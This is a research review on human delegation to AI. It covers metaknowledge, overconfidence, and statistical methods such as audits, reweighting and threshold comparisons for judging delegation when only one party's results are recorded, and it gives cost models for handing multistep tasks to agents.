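We would expect people who overestimate their own ability to use an AI too little. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju) tested this with 249 people, who received advice from an AI while answering multiple-choice questions about the logic of short passages. Those who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI significantly less than the others.

The researchers then gave some participants a tutorial that showed them the right answers and explained their mistakes. The tutorial made people's estimates of their performance more accurate, but the improvement in reliance and accuracy was small and not statistically significant overall. People who had overestimated themselves tended to rely on the AI more appropriately afterwards, but those who had underestimated themselves did significantly worse. The researchers suggest that learning how good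 they were may have made the underestimators feel superior to the AI.

This result makes sense when self-assessment and delegation are measured separately. When the AI is better at the task, people who underestimate themselves will follow it more often and may score higher as a result. Correcting their self-assessment without also telling them how good the AI is could easily make the team perform worse.

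The study used one overall estimate per person, which Fleming and Lau regard as a poor measure of metacognition. A person who expects 12 correct answers and gets 8 may be generally overconfident, may be unable to tell their right answers from their wrong ones (poor sensitivity), or may have scored low by chance. Confidence ratings for each answer would separate general overconfidence from poor sensitivity.

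He and colleagues interpret overestimation as an example of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who do badly at something overrate their performance. The usual explanation is that they lack the skill to notice their mistakes. *Skill and self-knowledge* disputes part of this. Evidence from movement and memory tasks suggests that unskilled people have less insight into their answers, but that this does not cause them to overrate their performance. If the same is true of other tasks, teaching people to spot their mistakes may not reduce their general overconfidence.

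### Explanations that lower confidence

Researchers usually study explanations of AI as a way to help people judge the AI, but explanations can also change how people judge themselves. Von Zahn, Liebich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing (Not) to Know*, asked 149 German estate agents to predict the listing prices of four apartments each, or delegate the predictions to an AI. Some agents first saw charts of how features such as living space affected the AI's predictions in general, but no explanations for the apartments they had to price.

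The agents were overconfident. Those without charts expected to come within 10% of the listing price 54% of the time but did so 11% of the time. Those with charts expected to do so 44% of the time and did so 14% of the time. The agents with charts also delegated more predictions (54% against 41%), and their team's average error was about €184,000, compared with about €335,000 without charts. But the AI alone would have had an average error of about €114,000, so even the agents with charts should have delegated every prediction.

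A second experiment measured confidence on each item. The researchers recruited 200 finance and insurance workers and analysed data from 152, who predicted for 30 loans whether the borrower had repaid. Seeing how the AI worked reduced overconfidence from 11.8 to 4.2 percentage points and raised the team's accuracy from 63.2% to 66.0%. Participants' overall beliefs about the AI's accuracy hardly changed, which suggests that the explanations worked mainly by changing what people thought of their own ability.

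Von Zahn and colleagues also report that the explanations helped people tell easier loans from harder ones. The improvement was small compared with what was possible. People in an earlier test had been right on 81% of the easier loans and 46% of the harder ones. Without explanations, participants were on average 70% confident about the easier loans and 68% about the harder ones. With explanations, the figures were 66% and 61%. The gap in confidence therefore grew from about 2 points to 5, still far below the 34-point gap in accuracy. Participants were underconfident about the easier loans even without explanations, and the explanations made this worse.

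Confidence dropped mainly among people who saw that the AI's reasoning differed from their own. Explanations that matched what people already believed had little effect on their confidence. If the AI's reasoning is wrong, people might therefore lose confidence in judgements that were better than the AI's.

Von Zahn and colleagues suggest that people delegate when they feel unable to do a task, without really comparing themselves with the AI. This rule would be excellent if people had perfect metaknowledge, but with ordinary metaknowledge it leads them to keep items on which they are fairly good but the AI is better, as the person in the running example did. Researchers could test whether people follow this rule by randomly assigning participants to receive different true facts about the AI's accuracy on different kinds of item, then checking whether their criterion for delegating changes.

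### Self-assessment with generative AI

Generative AI makes self-assessment harder because people often have to judge work they did not produce. Tsim and Gutoreva (2026), in *SCAN*, summarise research by Fernandes and colleagues, who found that as people relied on AI more, they became worse at detecting its errors but no less confident. People who knew more about AI assessed themselves less accurately, so teaching people about AI in general may not solve the problem.

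If someone writes a report with a language model and then rates the report's quality, the rating reflects their view of the joint result. It does not show whether they could have written the report alone, which they need to know when deciding whether to delegate. To find out, researchers should ask people, before they see any output, how well they would do alone, and should collect unaided work on at least some of the tasks.

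People's impressions of how much the AI helped can also mislead. Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, asked 297 people to write two professional briefs with AI. For the first brief, some used an interface that made them specify their goals and break the task into parts before the AI produced a draft. These participants wrote better briefs, but rated the AI as less helpful and the work as more demanding. Their second briefs were also better, even though by then everyone was using the ordinary interface. A company that chose between the two interfaces by asking users how helpful the AI was would probably pick the one that led to worse briefs.

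### Whether asking for confidence changes behaviour

Asking people how confident they are may make them think harder about whether to delegate. If so, a study that asks will overestimate how well people delegate in ordinary work, where nobody asks. The benefits that Kewenig and colleagues found make this plausible, although their interface required people to do much more than rate their confidence.

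In the studies by Fügener and colleagues, asking workers how certain they were did not seem to make much difference to how they scored or how often they delegated. Workers who could delegate freely scored 74.0% in the first study, which did not ask about certainty, and 74.8% in the second, which did. They delegated about one photograph in eight in both. The comparison is imperfect because the two studies recruited different people at different times.

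Workers reported more certainty when a low rating triggered automatic delegation. On a photograph that 70% of people could label, average certainty was about 2.9 out of 4 for workers who could delegate freely and 3.3 for those under the automatic rule. Fügener and colleagues suspect that some workers exaggerated to keep control. Companies that send work to an AI whenever an employee reports low confidence may also get exaggerated ratings.

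Researchers can reward honest ratings with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who believes an answer is 70% likely to be right expects a score of 0.21 if they say 70%, and 0.30 if they say 100%. This works only if the rating does not affect who does the item, because that would give people a reason to exaggerate.

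Researchers can easily test whether asking for ratings changes how people delegate by asking only a randomly chosen half of the participants. If both halves delegate equally often and their teams are equally accurate, asking probably did little to change the behaviour the ratings were meant to explain. If the half that gave ratings delegates better, the question may be worth adding to the interface.

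## Judging delegation when only one party's result is seen

Researchers in a laboratory can collect both parties' answers to every item, but a working system usually records only the answer of whoever did the work. In the 100-item example, it would record that the person got 39 of the 50 items they kept right (78%) and the AI got 40 of the 50 delegated items right (80%). These figures don't show how either would have done on the other's items, so a manager could wrongly conclude from them that the two are about equally good and that it hardly matters who does what.

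| | 50 kept items | 50 delegated items |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 78% (recorded) | 62% (hidden) |
| AI | 80% (hidden) | 80% (recorded) |

Delegation made a large difference on the delegated items, where the AI got 40 right and the person would have got 31. It would have made little difference on the kept items, where the person got 39 right and the AI would have got 40. The recorded rates are similar because people tend to keep the items they find easy. The 78% therefore measures the person's accuracy only on the easier items they kept, not on the ones they delegated.

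The better someone delegates, the more misleading the two rates become. A person with perfect metaknowledge would get all 70 kept items right, and the AI would get 20 of the other 30 right. The recorded rates would be 100% for the person and 67% for the AI, so the AI would look weaker even though it had added 20 correct answers.

### A missing answer or a missing truth

If the correct answer eventually becomes known for every item, whoever handled it, the only missing data are the answers each party would have given on the other's items. Rerunning the AI on the items the person kept recovers its answers. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that people cannot decide an old case again as if for the first time. People also use impressions that never enter the records. After rerunning the AI, a company would know three of the four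 figures in the table and lack only the person's 62%.

Rerunning the AI is not always possible. Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024) note in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* that a model may be expensive to run, that running it may expose sensitive data, and that its owner may be reluctant to give outside auditors answers the system never used.

Even less can be checked when the decision determines whether there is an outcome to observe. D'Amour advised a company that wanted to use machine learning to decide on small loans, as its loan officers had been doing. Repayment records showed who was right when an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but there were no such records when the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this difficulty. The "labels"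 are the true outcomes, and they are selective because people's decisions determine which ones are observed.

Medicine has the same problem when a treatment decision prevents doctors from finding out whether a patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) has experts guess what would have happened to such patients, and evaluates models on them separately from patients with known outcomes. This is better than dropping the uncertain patients, but the experts may share the mistaken beliefs of the doctors who made the original decisions.

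Sometimes the correct answer becomes known only for the cases that people handle. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies such a system, in which a language model answers some queries and passes others to human experts. Nobody can score the AI on the queries it answered. The experts' score is also uninformative if their answers are treated as the truth, because they are then right by definition.

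Several methods can recover some of the missing information. Some were designed for systems in which a fixed rule decides who does each item, and not all of those work when a person decides.

| Method | What it needs | Does it work when a person chooses? |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | Only the existing records | Yes, but the range is often wide |
| Random audit | The person redoes some delegated items | Yes, if the correct answers are known |
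| Random reassignment | Chance overrides some choices | Yes |
| Reweighting the records | Records that explain the choices | Seldom |
| Comparing different delegation rates | Similar items at each rate | Only within the same person |
| Comparing items near a threshold | A score that decides who acts | Only if the choice is turned into a score |
| Randomising the option to delegate | Some items with no choice | Yes |

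### Worst-case bounds

The most cautious method is to try every possible value for the missing results. The person in the example might have got anywhere from none to all of the 50 delegated items right, so their solo score lies between 39 and 89. The team scored 79, so delegation could have changed the score by anything from a loss of 10 to a gain of 40, and it is impossible to tell from the records alone whether it helped.

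The range is as wide as the share of items delegated. If someone delegates only 10 items in 100, the range is 10 percentage points, which may be narrow enough to be useful.

Reasonable assumptions can narrow the range of possible gains. One is that the person would do no better on the delegated items than on the kept ones, so they would get at most 39 right. Another is that they would do no worse than guessing on two-choice questions, so they would get at least 25 right. Their solo score would then be between 64 and 78, and delegation would have gained between 1 and 15 correct answers. The true gain is 9. The first assumption can fail for someone who delegates work because it is boring, since they may be very good at it.

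Bounds can occasionally settle a question even when many outcomes are missing. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study algorithms that affect two groups of people when outcomes are known for only some of those people. If the data show that the current algorithm does not offer the best available trade-off between accuracy and fairness, their method can construct another that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are.

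### Random audits

When the correct answers are known, the simplest remedy is to give the person a random sample of the items they delegated and ask them to do those as well. With 100 audited items and a true rate of 62%, the standard error is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100) = 4.9 percentage points.

The 95% interval would run from about 52% to 72%. That is enough to show that the AI, at 80%, does better on these items, but delegating them could add anywhere from about 8 to 28 points. Halving the margin of error would take 400 items.

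An audit of 100 items is a small burden if the person has delegated 5,000. It also puts nobody at risk, because the AI's answers are still the ones used and the person's are only recorded.

Researchers can make the audit's estimate slightly more precise by using the AI's results. In the example, the person would be right on 70% of the delegated items that the AI gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong. If the AI happened to be right on 90 of the 100 audited items, the sample would have too many easy items, and the person's score would be too high. To correct for this, researchers can calculate the person's accuracy separately for the two kinds of item and weight the results by the true share of each kind, 80% and 20%. This lowers the standard error to about 4.6 points, as much as auditing 12 more items would.

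The main weakness is that people may behave differently in an audit. They may rush if they know the answer doesn't count, or take unusual care if they know someone is checking. It is best to mix the audited items with ordinary work, without showing the AI's answer or mentioning that the person had delegated them.

A person's answer to an item that an AI has passed to them is not a reliable substitute for a solo answer, because being passed the item can change how they respond. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld some of its predictions and left those judgements to them. In those cases, the clinicians missed more conditions than they did without AI and undertreated patients as a result, possibly because they took the missing prediction to mean that nothing was wrong. Evaluations of such systems usually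 assume that when the AI withholds a prediction, people act as they would without AI.

An audit can sample some kinds of items more heavily than others. *Hidden Tails* (2026), which is about the risk of rare but severe losses, shows that it is best to start by revealing the missing outcomes that remove the most uncertainty for their cost. A hospital might therefore audit more of the scans where a mistake would be serious, then weight the results to match its usual mix of scans.

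### Random reassignment

An audit cannot recover outcomes that were never recorded. It can show that a loan officer would have refused an applicant whom the AI approved, but it adds nothing to the repayment records if the officer would also have approved the applicant, or if the AI refused them. To learn whether refused applicants would have repaid, the lender has to approve some applicants it would otherwise refuse.

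With random reassignment, the system overrides a small share of the person's choices about who does an item, and the newly assigned party's decision takes effect. Suppose it overrides one choice in ten. Out of 10,000 items like those in the example, the person would choose to keep 5,000 but do only 4,500 of them, getting 3,510 right. They would also do 500 items they had chosen to delegate, getting 310 right.

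Researchers then weight each result by one over its probability of being seen, a method known as inverse probability weighting. A kept item had a 90% chance of staying with the person, so it counts as 10/9 of an item. A returned item had a 10% chance of coming back, so it counts as ten:

3,510 × 10/9 + 310 × 10 = 3,900 + 3,100 = 7,000.

The estimate is 7,000 correct answers out of 10,000, which matches the person's solo score of 70%. The same calculation gives the AI's solo score, even if nobody can rerun the AI.

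Overriding choices sends some items to the wrong party. The 500 returned items lose about 90 correct answers, and the 500 kept items that go to the AI instead gain about 10, so the team's accuracy falls from 79% to 78.2%. Overriding fewer choices would reduce this loss, but the estimate would then depend on a few items with very large weights.

Palomba and colleagues consider random assignment impractical and unethical for systems that pass cases to human experts. This objection is serious for cancer scans but much less so for product photographs. A compromise is to override only choices that the person marks as a toss-up, where neither option is clearly worse. The results would apply only to those items, but they are the ones on which people most need advice about whether to delegate.

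### Reweighting the records

Many companies would rather correct existing records than interfere with anyone's choices. They can estimate how likely the person was to keep each kind of item, then give more weight to the kinds the person seldom kept.

Suppose half of the 100 questions are technical. The person keeps 35 of the 50 plain questions and gets 29 right, and keeps 15 of the 50 technical ones and gets 10 right. If their accuracy on each kind were the same for the questions they delegated, they would get about 72% of those right. This estimate is closer than the recorded 78% to the true 62%, but still ten points too high, because within each kind the person also kept the questions they found easier.

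A doubly robust estimate combines this weighting with a prediction. Write m for the predicted chance that the person is right on an item, e for the estimated chance that they keep it, K for whether they kept it (1 or 0), and S for whether they were right (1 or 0). Each item contributes

m + (K / e) × (S − m),

and the average over all items estimates the person's solo accuracy. A delegated item contributes only the prediction. A kept item also corrects the prediction for its error, and the correction counts for more if the person rarely keeps items of that kind. In large samples, the average is right if either the predictions or the estimated chances are right, which is where the name comes from.

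Having a second model doesn't help if both models lack the same information. In the example with technical questions, the doubly robust estimate for the delegated items is also 72%, because neither model includes what made the person keep one technical question and delegate another.

Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023), in *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, apply this method to classifiers that decline to answer some items. They want to know how well a classifier would have done if it had answered everything, and they show that the records can reveal this under two conditions:

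- Nothing outside the records may affect both whether the classifier answers and whether it is right.
- Every kind of item must have at least some chance of getting an answer.

A classifier tested on new data meets the first condition automatically, because its decision to answer depends only on the input, which researchers have, and possibly on a random draw. The second condition rules out a classifier that always declines below a fixed level of confidence, because it might be arbitrarily bad at the items it never answers. Choe and colleagues therefore require some randomness in the decision to decline, and argue that a policy may have to impose it in safety-critical uses.

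People usually fail the first condition because their choices to delegate depend on facts that aren't in the records. A tired person may delegate more and also make more mistakes, and someone may keep a photograph of a bird rather than delegate it because they used to own a bird.

Collecting better records can make the second condition fail instead. In the running example, the person's confidence ratings completely explain their choices, so no kept item is rated "guessing" or "unsure", and there are no such items to give more weight to. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for selection often fail on such data even when the records include everything relevant. Reweighting is therefore a weak method for judging human delegators unless chance partly determines who does the work.

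### Comparing different delegation rates

Lakkaraju and colleagues developed a method called contraction, which relies on some decision-makers being more lenient than others. Suppose a court assigns defendants to judges at random. For every 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge releases 70, and 12 of those 70 are rearrested. Researchers want to know whether an algorithm would choose whom to release better than the strict judge.

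The comparison starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and removes the 20 the algorithm rates as most dangerous. This leaves 70, the same number the strict judge released. The outcomes of all 70 are known because the lenient judge released them. If 9 were rearrested, the algorithm did better than the strict judge at the same release rate.

Unlike reweighting, the method does not require the judges' reasons to be on record, which is a major advantage. However, it cannot evaluate release rates above 90%, and the estimate is noisy if the most lenient judge handled few cases. D'Amour notes that pooling data from two groups of decisions in a randomised trial gives tighter bounds than using the more lenient group alone.

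Contraction does not apply directly to delegation. A released defendant presumably behaves much the same whichever judge released them, so outcomes from one judge's cases can stand in for those missing from another's. In delegation, the missing result is the person's own answer to an item they delegated. Someone who keeps 90% of the items may do so because they are better at the task, so their answers do not show how a colleague who keeps 50% would have done on the items that colleague delegated.

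The comparison does work within one person if something unrelated to the items changes how much they delegate. For example, a company could impose a small charge for each delegation on randomly chosen days. Suppose the person in the example responds on those days by also keeping the items they rate "unsure". They would keep 80 items and get 60 right on average, instead of keeping 50 and getting 39 right. That means they would get 21 of the 30 extra items right, or 70%. The AI would get 24 of those 30 right, so the person is right to delegate them on ordinary days.

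The person's own results on the 20 items they still delegate remain unseen, so their solo score could be anywhere from 60 to 80. The method also assumes that the charge affects only which items the person keeps. If having more to do makes them hurry, they will do worse on all the items they keep, and the extra items will look harder than they are.

### Comparing items near a threshold

Some systems use a score to decide who does each item. A hospital might let an AI report every scan on which its confidence is at least 90% and send the rest to a radiologist. Scans at 89.9% and 90.1% are almost equally difficult, but different parties report them. If radiologists are right on 84% of the scans just below the threshold and the AI is right on 91% of those just above it, the AI is about 7 percentage points better at that level of difficulty, and the hospital should probably lower the threshold.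 Economists call this kind of comparison a regression discontinuity design.

Palomba and colleagues use it for what they call deferring systems, in which a model passes some items to people. They use it when each party's answers are available only for the items that party handled. If researchers can rerun the model, Palomba and colleagues recommend calculating the effect on the deferred items directly, by subtracting the model's accuracy on those items from the people's.

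Both methods were tested on one artificial dataset and four real ones. In a dataset of social media posts, the system had to find hate speech and offensive language. On the 10% of posts that the system ranked as most in need of a person, people were 29.5 percentage points more accurate than the model. If people had handled every post, their advantage would have been only 1.9 points, so the system was good at choosing which posts to pass on. On photographs of galaxies, people were less accurate than the model whenever the system gave them more than about 30% of the images.

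The researchers also report that passing chest X-rays to people helped male patients but not female ones. When people handled a fifth of the X-rays, the gain was 26.2 points for men, and smaller and not statistically significant for women. The evidence for a difference between men and women is weak because the test set contained only about 880 images, of which people handled fewer than 200. A gain that is significant in one group but not in the other also does not show that the groups differ.

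The artificial data were a useful check on the threshold method because they were built so that each party was better at some items. When the model handled 20% of the items, it was 35.6 points more accurate than people at the threshold, so it should have handled more. When it handled 60%, people were 48.5 points more accurate at the threshold. The gap was close to zero when the model handled 40% to 50%, which was also when the whole system was most accurate.

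Most results for the real datasets were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Only items near the threshold carry much information, so the method needs far more data than an audit. It also gives no estimate for items far from the threshold. If the system has used several thresholds at different times, however, researchers can estimate effects between those thresholds.

The method assumes that only the party handling the item changes abruptly at the threshold. Researchers cannot prove this, but they can look for signs that it is false, such as an unusual number of items just to one side of the threshold, or a jump in accuracy at a made-up threshold. The galaxy data failed both tests, apparently because most of the scores were almost identical. Palomba and colleagues also warn that people may try harder on items they know the model has passed to them.

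When people choose freely whether to delegate, there is no score or threshold. A company could create both by asking for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 and automatically delegating every item rated below 60. But some workers in Fügener and colleagues' study seem to have exaggerated their certainty to keep control of their photographs. Such exaggeration would put items that a person found hard just above 60, making that person look worse than they are. An unusually large number of ratings of 60 or 61 would be a warning sign.

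### Randomising the option to delegate

Researchers can also leave individual choices alone and randomise whether the person has the AI at all. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) did this with a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, who decided whether arrested people could go free on a signature or had to deposit cash bail. In a random half of the cases, the judge saw a recommendation based on a risk score. The judge always made the final decision, which made the trial possible in a setting where nobody would have let an algorithm decide.

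Bail decisions are hard to evaluate because one kind of mistake can't be seen. Nobody finds out when a judge demands cash bail from someone who would have behaved well without it, whereas if someone released on a signature commits a crime, the mistake is on record.

Randomisation solves this for the comparison between the two groups. Because chance decided which cases came with a recommendation, both groups should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released on a signature. Whenever the judge does not release such a person, the judge makes a mistake that cannot be seen. If the judge releases 10 fewer of these people in one group, that group must have 10 more unseen mistakes, even though the total remains unknown.

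Suppose that each group has 1,000 cases:

| | Without recommendation | With recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released on a signature | 770 | 750 |
| Released and arrested again | 180 | 170 |
| Released and not arrested again | 590 | 580 |

The recommendation prevented 10 visible mistakes and caused 10 invisible ones, so the total number of mistakes stayed the same. A court that counted only new arrests would have called it a success. D'Amour shows that the calculation needs just two familiar figures. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, then

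change in mistakes = 2 × change in new arrests − change in releases,

which gives 2 × (−10) − (−20) = 0.

The real trial had a similar result. In an interim analysis of 1,891 cases, the judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but did not make significantly more or fewer mistakes. Someone who measured only agreement would have thought the recommendation was working.

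The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided alone, so the researchers could only put bounds on how well it would have done. The uncertainty comes from cases in which the judge demanded cash and the algorithm would have released the person, which made up 9.4% of the cases without a recommendation. In each one, either the judge or the algorithm was wrong, so the difference between their error rates could lie anywhere in a range of about 19 points. Combining the cases with and without a recommendation narrowed the range enough to show that the algorithm would have demanded cash unnecessarily more often than the judge did. The same was true of Llama 3, an older language model that the researchers gave the same information.

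This approach suits human delegation because it makes no assumption about why people make the choices they do. The option to delegate would replace the recommendation as the treatment. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) describes a related method by Ida and colleagues, who use data from experiments or similar studies to decide who should have to join a programme, who should be left out and who should choose for themselves. A study of delegation could similarly split items at random into thirds, with the person handling one third, the AI handling another, and the person choosing whether to delegate each item in the last.

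With items like those in the example, the three groups would average 70%, 80% and 79%. Subtraction then gives the person's hidden accuracy on the items they would delegate. Of their 70 correct answers in 100, 39 come from the items they would keep, so the other 31 must come from the 50 they would delegate, an accuracy of 62%. About 500 items each in the compulsory-work and free-choice groups would make this estimate as precise as an audit of 100 items.

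The comparison between 70% and 79% also understates the effect of delegation on the delegated items. Palomba and colleagues point out that a system's overall gain has to be divided by the share of items delegated. Here, 9 points divided by one half gives 18 points, the difference between the AI's 80% and the person's 62% on those items.

Randomising item by item assumes that what happens on one item does not affect the next. Ben-Michael and colleagues looked only at first arrests to make this assumption more plausible. It is doubtful for delegation because someone who has to do every third item may tire sooner, and someone who sees the AI's results may learn from them. Assigning people or whole days to each group would reduce these effects, but the study would need many more items.

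## Deciding whether a multistep task should have gone to an agent

Someone who asks an AI agent to prepare a market report or fix a faulty program hands over dozens of connected decisions at once. They have to write a brief, then check the result, which may be only partly right, and perhaps repair it. To judge whether they should have delegated the task, researchers therefore need to know how much of the person's time delegating took and how serious any remaining mistakes were, as well as how many answers were right or wrong.

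### How errors build up

Suppose a task has ten steps and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, all ten steps will be right in

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%

of attempts. To get the whole task right 95% of the time, the agent would have to be right on each step about 99.5% of the time.

Errors in real tasks are seldom independent. An agent that misreads the brief, for example, may get every step wrong. Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time. If all its errors fall in the same 5% of attempts, it will complete 95% of tasks correctly. If no attempt contains more than one error, it will complete only 50% correctly. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact completion rate, even when errors aren't independent, if researchers measure each step's rate only on attempts where all the earlier steps were right.

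Agents can also correct their own mistakes. If this one fixed half of its errors before moving on, about 78% of attempts would end with all ten steps correct.

Mistakes usually cause more trouble the later someone notices them. If an agent misreads a column in the second step of a ten-step data analysis, a person who notices at once repeats one step, while a person who notices at the end may have to repeat nine. If a client notices the mistake, the other consequences may outweigh the work of fixing it.

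Partial success makes scoring harder still. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026), 20 professionals had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees would leave a company, with help from a coding agent. Participants were told that the data did not record who had left, so they had to construct a substitute measure. The notebooks they handed in ranged from 0% to 100% complete, with a median of 50%. But 11 of the 20 made the same basic mistake of building the substitute from the variables they then used to predict it, which produces a high but meaningless accuracy figure.

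In a study by Ma and colleagues, participants who delegated more completed more of the task but were also more likely to hand in invalid work. Measuring completeness alone would have made heavy delegation look successful. Because the study had only 20 people and one task, Ma and colleagues treat their findings as hypotheses for larger studies to test.

### A cost rule

One way to combine all this is to express everything in hours of the person's time. Delegating is the cheaper choice if

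b + v + (1 − p)[q·h + (1 − q)·L] < h,

where

- h is the time the task takes by hand
- b is the time to brief the agent
- v is the time to check its work
- p is the chance that the agent succeeds
- q is the chance that the person catches a failure
- L is the loss from a failure they miss, converted into hours.

The person always spends b and v. If the agent fails and they notice, they also spend h doing the task themselves. If they don't notice the failure, they lose L.

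As an illustration with invented numbers, take a task that needs 4 hours by hand, half an hour to brief and an hour to check. The agent succeeds 60% of the time, and the person catches 80% of its failures. If a missed failure costs 10 hours, delegation costs

0.5 + 1 + 0.4 × (0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10) = 3.58 hours,

which is less than 4. If a missed failure costs 20 hours, delegation costs 4.38 hours, and the person should do the task by hand. The agent, the brief and the checking are the same in both cases, so no measure of the agent's ability could show which choice was right.

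The person could also skip the check, which saves an hour, but every failure then results in the loss L. With the other numbers unchanged, the best choice depends on L as follows.

| Loss from a missed failure | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 7 hours | Delegate without checking |
| About 7 to 15 hours | Delegate and check |
| Above about 15 hours | Do the task by hand |

Someone who never checks an agent's work may be behaving sensibly if the agent's mistakes do little harm, but a study that treats unchecked delegation as over-reliance would count this as a fault.

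### A formal model of delegating and checking

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, analyse the same choice in more detail. In their model, the person can fail too. If w is the chance that the person does the task correctly, a delegated task succeeds with probability

p + (1 − p)·q·w,

and a task done by hand succeeds with probability w. A person who never fails would face exactly the cost rule above, provided that the time for the brief counts as part of the cost of running the agent.

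Ignoring human mistakes makes delegation look worse than it is and can reverse the conclusion about whether to delegate. Suppose the person in the example has a 10% chance of making a mistake that nobody notices, and each unnoticed mistake loses 20 hours. Doing the task by hand then takes an average of 4 + 0.1 × 20 = 6 hours. Delegating takes about 5 hours, even allowing for mistakes the person makes when redoing the agent's failures.

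Huang and colleagues also let the person choose how much effort to put into checking. More effort catches more failures, but each extra bit catches fewer than the last and is more burdensome. They prove that the best plan is always to do the task by hand, to delegate without checking, or to delegate with a particular amount of checking. A small change in someone's skill at checking can make them switch abruptly from one plan to another. A sudden jump in how often people delegate is therefore weak evidence that their trust has changed.

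The model separates the worker's interests from the employer's. Suppose the worker loses 5 hours to a missed failure and the employer loses 20. In the illustration, the worker loses the fewest hours by delegating without checking, an average of 2.5. Under the same plan, the employer loses an average of 8.5 hours, more than twice as many as if the worker did the task by hand. A study that scores workers' choices therefore has to state whose losses it counts, since this choice is good for the worker but bad for the employer.

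A better agent can make this conflict worse. If the agent succeeded only 25% of the time, this worker would do the task by hand, and the employer would lose 4 hours. At 35%, the worker would delegate without checks, and the employer would lose 13.5 hours.

Two of the model's extensions are also useful for measurement. In one, people misjudge the agent. Someone who believes that the agent in the example succeeds 70% of the time will delegate even when a missed failure adds 20 hours, because they expect to spend 3.66 hours when the true expected time is 4.38. In the other, people can repair faulty work without starting again. If repairs took half as long as doing the task from scratch, delegation would take an expected 3.74 hours and become the right choice. The rule can therefore account for partial success as the share of the work that still needs doing.

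To show how real data could supply the numbers, Huang and colleagues used records of one clinician who diagnosed 38 chest X-rays with and without AI. The clinician was right on 17 cases alone and 15 with the AI, but took about a third less time with it. The AI alone was right on 14. The model assumes that a clinician who notices an AI error redoes the case and is right as often as when working alone. On that assumption, the clinician noticed only 9.3% of the AI's errors, since the two together got just one more case right than the AI alone.

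The 9.3% figure depends on a single case. With one fewer correct diagnosis it would be zero, and with one more it would be nearly 19%. The calculation also assumes that the clinician never changed a correct AI answer to a wrong one, so correcting four errors and introducing three would give the same 9.3%. Giving people work with known faults measures q directly, which is much more informative than inferring it from totals.

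### Criteria for choosing tasks

People rarely know p, q or L with any precision, so they need features of a task that they can judge beforehand. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, propose a long list. The features that bear most directly on the cost rule are:

- verifiability, meaning how easily someone can check the result, which affects v and q
- reversibility and criticality, meaning whether anyone can undo the effects and how much a failure matters, which affect L
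- uncertainty about the task or its surroundings, which affects p.

Drafting an email and sending one may need the same skill from the agent, but the person can delete a bad draft.

Tomašev and colleagues also recommend "contract-first decomposition", which means delegating a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result, and otherwise splitting it until each part can be verified that way. This should raise q and catch errors earlier, but each part needs its own brief and check. Under the cost rule, splitting the example task into four parts would not be worthwhile if each took half an hour to brief and another half hour to check, because those steps alone would use up the 4 hours.

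For the same reason, they describe a "complexity floor" below which delegation is not worthwhile. In the illustration with a loss of 10 hours, the floor is about 3.4 hours of work by hand if nothing else changes. In practice, short tasks usually need shorter briefs and less checking, so the real floor would be lower. The researchers have not tested their proposed framework on people. A first test could check whether ratings of these features predict which delegated tasks take more time than they save.

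### Return on delegation

Many companies measure the benefit of agents by the time people save. In the illustration, the person spends an average of 2.78 hours on a delegated task, including the brief, the check and any work they redo, and saves 1.22 hours. That saving doesn't account for the failures they miss. If each missed failure loses 10 hours, the average loss is 0.8 hours per task, leaving a net gain of 0.42 hours. If each loses 20 hours, the average loss is 1.6 hours, and delegating results in a net loss of 0.38 hours.

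*Work Agents* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent research, calls for a broader measure, the return on delegation. This weighs the benefits of delegating against computing costs and the effort of specifying the task, supervising the agent, correcting its work and fitting the result into later work. The survey cites a comparison in which the same language model had similar success rates but very different computing costs depending on the software that ran it.

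It also cites evidence that agents with similar accuracy can need different amounts of human checking to reach the same standard. Researchers should therefore measure checking time for each agent instead of inferring it from the success rate.

For benefits, Xu and colleagues consider whether people accept the work and whether it proves useful. A report can meet every requirement and still not affect the decision it was written for. They cite a natural experiment on the petition site Change.org, where AI writing assistance changed the language of petitions without improving outcomes across the platform.

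Delegation can have drawbacks that neither the cost rule nor this list covers. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) models a student who can write an essay or have an AI write it, and counts the knowledge the student gives up as a drawback of delegating. In the illustration with a loss of 10 hours, delegating saves only 0.42 hours, so giving up knowledge worth half an hour would reverse the choice. People may also enjoy the work. In the survey behind *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, people who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling were less keen to hand it over. Researchers who omit such drawbacks may mistake a reasonable preference for poor judgement.

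### Scoring the choice, the brief, the checking and the work

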